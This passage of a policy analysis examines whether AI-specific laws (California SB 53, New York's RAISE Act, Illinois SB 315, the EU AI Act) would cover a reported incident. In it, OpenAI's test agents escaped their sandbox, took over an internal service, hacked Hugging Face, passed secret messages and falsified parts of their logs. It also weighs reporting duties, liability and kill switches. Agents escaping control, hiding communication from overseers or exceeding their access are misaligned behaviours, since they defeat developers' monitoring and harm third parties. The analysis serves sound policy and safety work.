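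Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse can't make a company write a fix or a hospital install one. A&O Shearman thinks putting the Treasury in charge suggests an important role for the financial sector. The firm also notes that several sectors already have their own bodies for sharing warnings, and officials will have to work out how the clearinghouse fits in with them.

Defenders have also received early access to powerful models. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 200. That is about one for every 1,600 organisations that CISA expected its reporting rule to cover, although a software maker that fixes its product can protect thousands of customers. The order lets developers and the government choose these "trusted partners" together. It gives organisations such as rural hospitals no right to be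 chosen, and A&O Shearman notes that it sets no selection criteria.

Britain has started using AI to find flaws in its own systems. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments, and that the government would extend the work urgently. It is hard to say how much safer the departments are without knowing how many of the flaws were serious or how many remain. Officials needed no new statute for this work, and fixing a flaw helps against every attacker who might have used it.

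AISI also tests some models before release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its work depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Narayan said officials had been working with developers and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models, which suggests that access was not guaranteed. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, about as many people as ENISA's entire staff.

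In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published non-binding guidelines on building AI systems securely, and agencies from 18 countries signed up to them. The guidelines advise developers to protect their models, test them before release and plan for incidents. They are mainly about protecting an AI system from attackers, so they would have helped more against someone trying to steal OpenAI's weights than in preventing OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes an international warning about the risks of using AI agents.

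Agencies are less prepared for a large attack by AI agents that nobody controls. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. In October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Narayan said the NCSC, AISI and the department for digital policy were taking "the first steps" towards a response plan.

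### Whether this is enough

The NCSC's advice supports the view that agencies don't need special rules for AI. The agency tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install security updates within hours, replace equipment they can't maintain and keep tested backups. It accepts that little of this is new. These measures would also hinder a human hacker, and an organisation that takes them doesn't need to know whether its attacker is using AI.

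But the agencies can't make most organisations follow this advice. The NCSC's recommended standards are voluntary for most British companies, and the NCSC thinks the latest models are most likely to break into the companies that ignore them. This is mainly a gap in general security law, and Parliament could narrow it without mentioning AI.

Speed is a harder problem. If a company noticed an intruder as soon as an attack began, and the attack took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the test, the attacker would finish more than eight hours before the company's first report was due under the British bill. The report could still help the NCSC warn other organisations, but probably too late to save the first victim. Only the victim's own defences, or whoever runs the model, could stop the attack in time.

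Ministers don't sound confident in the present arrangements. In October Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's healthcare breach (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In November Kelly (2026, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*) reported that MPs had warned in a survey that the country was unprepared. A House of Lords committee had already criticised the government's preparations.

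These warnings don't in themselves show that the law is inadequate. Officials can expect crimes that the law already covers, and ministers who are asking Parliament for powers have a reason to stress the danger. But Narayan also told Parliament that the government couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. In the Cabinet Office release he told those companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal rather than an order, because nobody needs a licence to release an AI model in Britain. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability when it launched the model. AISI published its results about two weeks later, and according to Constantin, they support that rating.

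The government is also reconsidering who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that it promised in October's budget to consult on the question in 2027. Britain has long relied on voluntary codes for software makers. Last year's attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Making vendors liable could encourage them to remove flaws before attackers find them, with or without AI. But the promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers haven't said whether they want to let victims sue, put new duties on vendors or do both. The consultation may still be running when downloadable models reach the level that AISI measured in November.

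## What AI-specific rules would add

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed an advanced-AI law that fills some gaps in general cyber-security law. The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of how much the four laws add to it.

### What the four laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model must report certain incidents and publish basic information about new releases. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

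New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and much of the same wording. New York's governor signed one version in December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent safety audits.

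The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they must assess and mitigate such risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
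| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Cyber misuse | Publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risks | As California | As California | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
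| Security of weights | Publish and follow a policy for unreleased weights | As California | As California | Adequate security |
| Internal testing and use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | As California | As California | Mostly outside the Act until a model is on the market |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
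| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws cover only a small part of cyber misuse. They address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must generally act "with no meaningful human oversight". The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a campaign like theirs might not count even if it did that much damage. None of the three laws expressly requires developers to look for customers who are hacking.

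The state laws let a developer decide how much security its model weights need. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, but a weak policy can satisfy the law if the developer follows it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. The EU's duty is stricter, because the Commission can judge whether security is adequate. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice covers insider threats as well as unauthorised access to networks.

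The most useful part of SB 53 may be that it lets California penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. The framework must explain how the company manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company left off during its hacking tests, California could seek up to $1 million for each violation without proving that anyone intended a break-in. The threat of penalties also gives developers a reason to promise little. California's complaint against OpenAI does not cite SB 53 on its first page.

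### Whether SB 53 required a report on Hugging Face

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the attack. SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories.

| Category | What happened at Hugging Face | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | The agents took datasets, source code and credentials, and nobody was hurt | No |
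| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No deaths or injuries, and no sign of $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs | Arguable |

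Only the last category could apply, because it doesn't require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) breaks this category into three elements and finds each uncertain.

One element is deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that METR found agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their logs. An agent that falsifies a log its developer could use to monitor it seems to meet this element.

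The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI, so this exclusion probably doesn't apply. It would apply to a test in which researchers tempted a model to falsify its logs. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad.

The hardest element to prove is that the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the attack fell far short of an event that injures dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars of property. California could reply that hundreds of agents had jointly broken into a real company against their developer's wishes, and that the same behaviour at a hospital or power company could be disastrous. But California would have to show an increase in that risk, and OpenAI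 could say the attack only revealed abilities the company already knew about.

A report probably wasn't required, but the case was less clear than state officials suggested. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Officials reached that view before the best evidence on deception was public. OpenAI published its detailed account on 26 August, and METR's findings also came out late that month.

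Arnold and Llerena point out that, under the reporting law, a developer has to report an incident only if it involved deception or increased risk, but the state may need the report to find out whether it did. The developer makes the initial judgement, and it has an interest in deciding that the incident falls below the threshold.

Legislators set the high threshold deliberately. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated", but the law's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

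Even if the law had applied, the required report on the Hugging Face attack might have added little. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were linked to the attack, so the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The law also requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would not have had to explain how the agents escaped or what warnings staff had received.

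### The same attack under the other three laws

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so the same arguments apply. Neither law was in force in July 2026. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company in January 2027, OpenAI would have to decide within 72 hours whether the incident qualified, but it could still conclude that the incident didn't.

An earlier version of New York's law would have been more likely to require a report. According to Mondaq, its examples of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and unauthorised access to weights. The event had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm, but the harm didn't need to have occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that this version also banned deploying a model that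 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

The final text of New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) kept one advantage over California's. It lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and the office might use this power to ask for reports of escapes that harm nobody. The office can also share summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, whereas California's law expressly provides for sharing incident reports but restricts access to those summaries.

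Illinois's audits could reveal problems that a developer doesn't report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to assess the developer's internal controls and gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. But the audits don't start until 2028, and because they are annual, an auditor is unlikely to catch an agent while it is escaping.

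The EU is the most likely to have required a report. Its code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to BCLP. Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that providers must send updates every four weeks and a final report, covering matters such as the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has signed the code. If the code applied, the five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 25 July.

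The attack came from an internal test, which complicates applying the EU AI Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The exclusion may cover the unreleased model, but whether it covers GPT-5.6 Sol depends partly on whether that model was already on the EU market. In any case, the Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

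### How far the AI Act reaches misuse

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in education or the courts. An agent that writes software isn't necessarily classed as high-risk, even if a criminal could use it to break into a bank. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

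The code is voluntary, but a provider that ignores it must still show that it has dealt with systemic risks in some other way. The definition of systemic risk in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public security, which would seem to cover large-scale hacking. Article 55 doesn't say how closely to monitor customers or when to cut them off, so the code matters a great deal in practice.

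Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. An agent's risk can change when a user gives it a password or a new tool. The model's developer may not know about the change, and the company that deployed the agent may not understand the model. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which could slow the response to a fast attack. These problems concern agents on the market, but the Hugging Face case shows that an agent can do harm before it reaches the market.

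### A better rule on reporting

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report loss of control and model theft even if nobody was harmed. They also want reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. Regulators could then ask whether similar incidents had happened before, how long the company took to notice, and what it would change before testing again.

The reporting deadline also matters. With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had the power to make OpenAI stop the tests.

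On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The takeover of OpenAI's own service was a more useful warning, but the rule might not cover it.

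OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, and an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said a stronger law could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but few small companies train models with 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that runs hacking tests should be able to afford to monitor them.

A larger drawback is that authorities could miss important reports among many minor ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, a short initial notice when staff are busy stopping an attack, and strong confidentiality. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Combined, anonymised reports would suit most of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed only to California's investigators, but would be less suitable when the authorities may need to contact a victim.

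Some reporting duties don't need an AI-specific rule. A legislature could require anyone who discovers that software they run has entered someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner promptly. The rule would cover computer worms as well as AI agents, and it would have legally required Anthropic to notify its victims, which the company chose to do. A duty to report escapes within a developer's own network would be harder to write in such general terms, because ordinary software rarely breaks out of a test environment.

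### Other ways to fill the gaps

Governments could also change hacking law, security law or civil liability, or rely on developers' cooperation. The table matches these proposals to the questions about offences, liability, detection and prevention.

| Proposal | Question it helps to answer | Main cost | Support and opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An offence of recklessly releasing or running a dangerous agent | Is the act an offence? Can a company be held liable? | Developers may avoid learning about risks | Mishcon de Reya raises the idea; opponents of new criminal law fear it would discourage experiments |
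| A defence for good-faith security researchers | Is the act an offence? It would protect some people the law now covers | Criminals may pose as researchers | The CyberUp Campaign wants reform to protect researchers |
| Security duties for AI developers | Can authorities detect it? Must anyone prevent it? | Compliance work and slower research | Britain is seeking powers; OpenAI wants stronger protection during development; a16z opposes regulating development |
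| Easier civil claims | Can a company be held liable? | Developers may pay for harm they couldn't foresee, and disclose less | Kurbalija wants companies held responsible; some Illinois legislators have considered the opposite |
| Voluntary testing | Can authorities detect dangerous abilities? No duty to prevent attacks | Delays, and pressure behind closed doors | The Trump administration supports it; Sacks reportedly warned it could become licensing |
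| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Must anyone prevent it? | Little benefit unless someone is watching | State senator Scott Wiener supported one; OpenAI opposed his bill |

### Changing hacking law

An offence of recklessly releasing or testing a dangerous agent would most directly address the missing mental element. OpenAI's decision to resume tests on 7 July would be important evidence, but a jury would still need to decide whether the people who approved the tests understood the risk.

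Such an offence would be easiest to prove against a company that kept good records, so it would work best alongside a duty to monitor. Few current proposals to reform the CFAA address this problem. Ramaswamy's "enterprise" offence, for example, would not apply to an AI developer running a test.

A defence for good-faith researchers would protect people who test systems for flaws, but it would not make OpenAI any more liable. Portugal adopted such an exemption in 2025, with conditions such as promptly reporting the flaw. Mishcon de Reya warns that companies defending themselves against AI agents may break the law by taking measures that reach beyond their own systems, and that an attacker could pretend to be a defender. A defence limited to finding and reporting flaws would be safer than one that let victims hack back.

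Legal protection would also not ensure that defenders can use commercial AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' logs with such models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Mishcon de Reya. The models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Changing the Computer Misuse Act would not have solved this, but a system for giving trusted defenders access might have.

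### Security law and civil liability

Extending security law to developers would help most with the theft of model weights. NIS2 already requires some cloud providers to take security measures proportionate to the risk, and a legislature could apply the same duty to anyone who trains a sufficiently capable model, including in a private data centre. The rule could cover staff access and the isolation of hacking tests as well as outside attackers. Britain's proposed amendment on AI incidents would do part of this, depending on what ministers put in the regulations.

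The main choice is between naming specific measures and setting a general standard. Inspectors could easily check compliance with a rule that every hacking test must run without an internet connection, but the rule might not cover the route that OpenAI's agents used to escape, an internal service meant only to fetch software packages. A general duty to prevent escape could cover that route, but companies would be less sure how to comply. Regulators usually deal with this by combining a general duty with guidance that they can update.

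Civil liability would give victims a way to get compensation and could make careless testing more expensive. California's AB 316 already stops developers from blaming an AI's autonomy, but a victim such as Hugging Face may still be unable to recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. A legislature could let victims recover the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion by someone else's agent without having to prove intent. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how a developer runs its tests. Victims would be compensated only if they could find out whose agent broke in and the developer had enough money to pay.

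By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would encourage publication and make costs more predictable. But a developer that published a protocol and then carelessly failed to follow it could avoid paying for the worst accidents, which a safety law most needs to prevent.

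### Voluntary testing and the June export controls

Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A shorter period burdens developers less but gives officials less time to test.

The government soon went beyond cooperation. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

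The episode shows that the government was unwilling to wait for its own voluntary framework once it was worried about a model. After that, a developer could hardly treat an official request as optional. The episode doesn't show that Anthropic broke a voluntary agreement under the order, because agencies had 60 days to develop the tests for deciding which models the order covered, and only ten days had passed.

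Opponents of new rules could fairly argue that export controls are existing law and worked within days. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for making a company isolate an internal test or protect its model weights from spies. They also did not require the government to publish its criteria for deciding which models were too dangerous. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would formally be a greater burden on developers but might be more predictable for them.

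Voluntary investigations have limits too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its agents' behaviour, but only between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report is valuable evidence of what the agents did, but an official investigator would also want to know why staff let the tests continue.

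### Kill switches

SB 1047, an earlier California bill by Wiener, would have required large developers to have a way of shutting down their models, known as a kill switch, and to undergo annual outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Eight members of Congress had opposed the bill, calling the risks "hypothetical". A federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is also named after the kill switch.

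Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He may be right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, as it could under SB 53, but the state would not have had to show deception, which SB 53 also requires.

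The kill switch itself would probably have made no difference in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents, since they were running on its own computers, but it didn't know they had been inside Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended. A shutdown rule would have to require monitoring and specify who must stop a test when an alert goes off, since OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert on 27 June.

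A duty to shut down a service would be more useful if the service had many customers and the developer discovered that its agents were attacking hospitals or banks. But shutting down the whole service could also disrupt hospitals and banks that depended on it, so the developer would need a way to stop only some of the agents. The developer could not stop a model that an attacker had downloaded and was running on their own computer.
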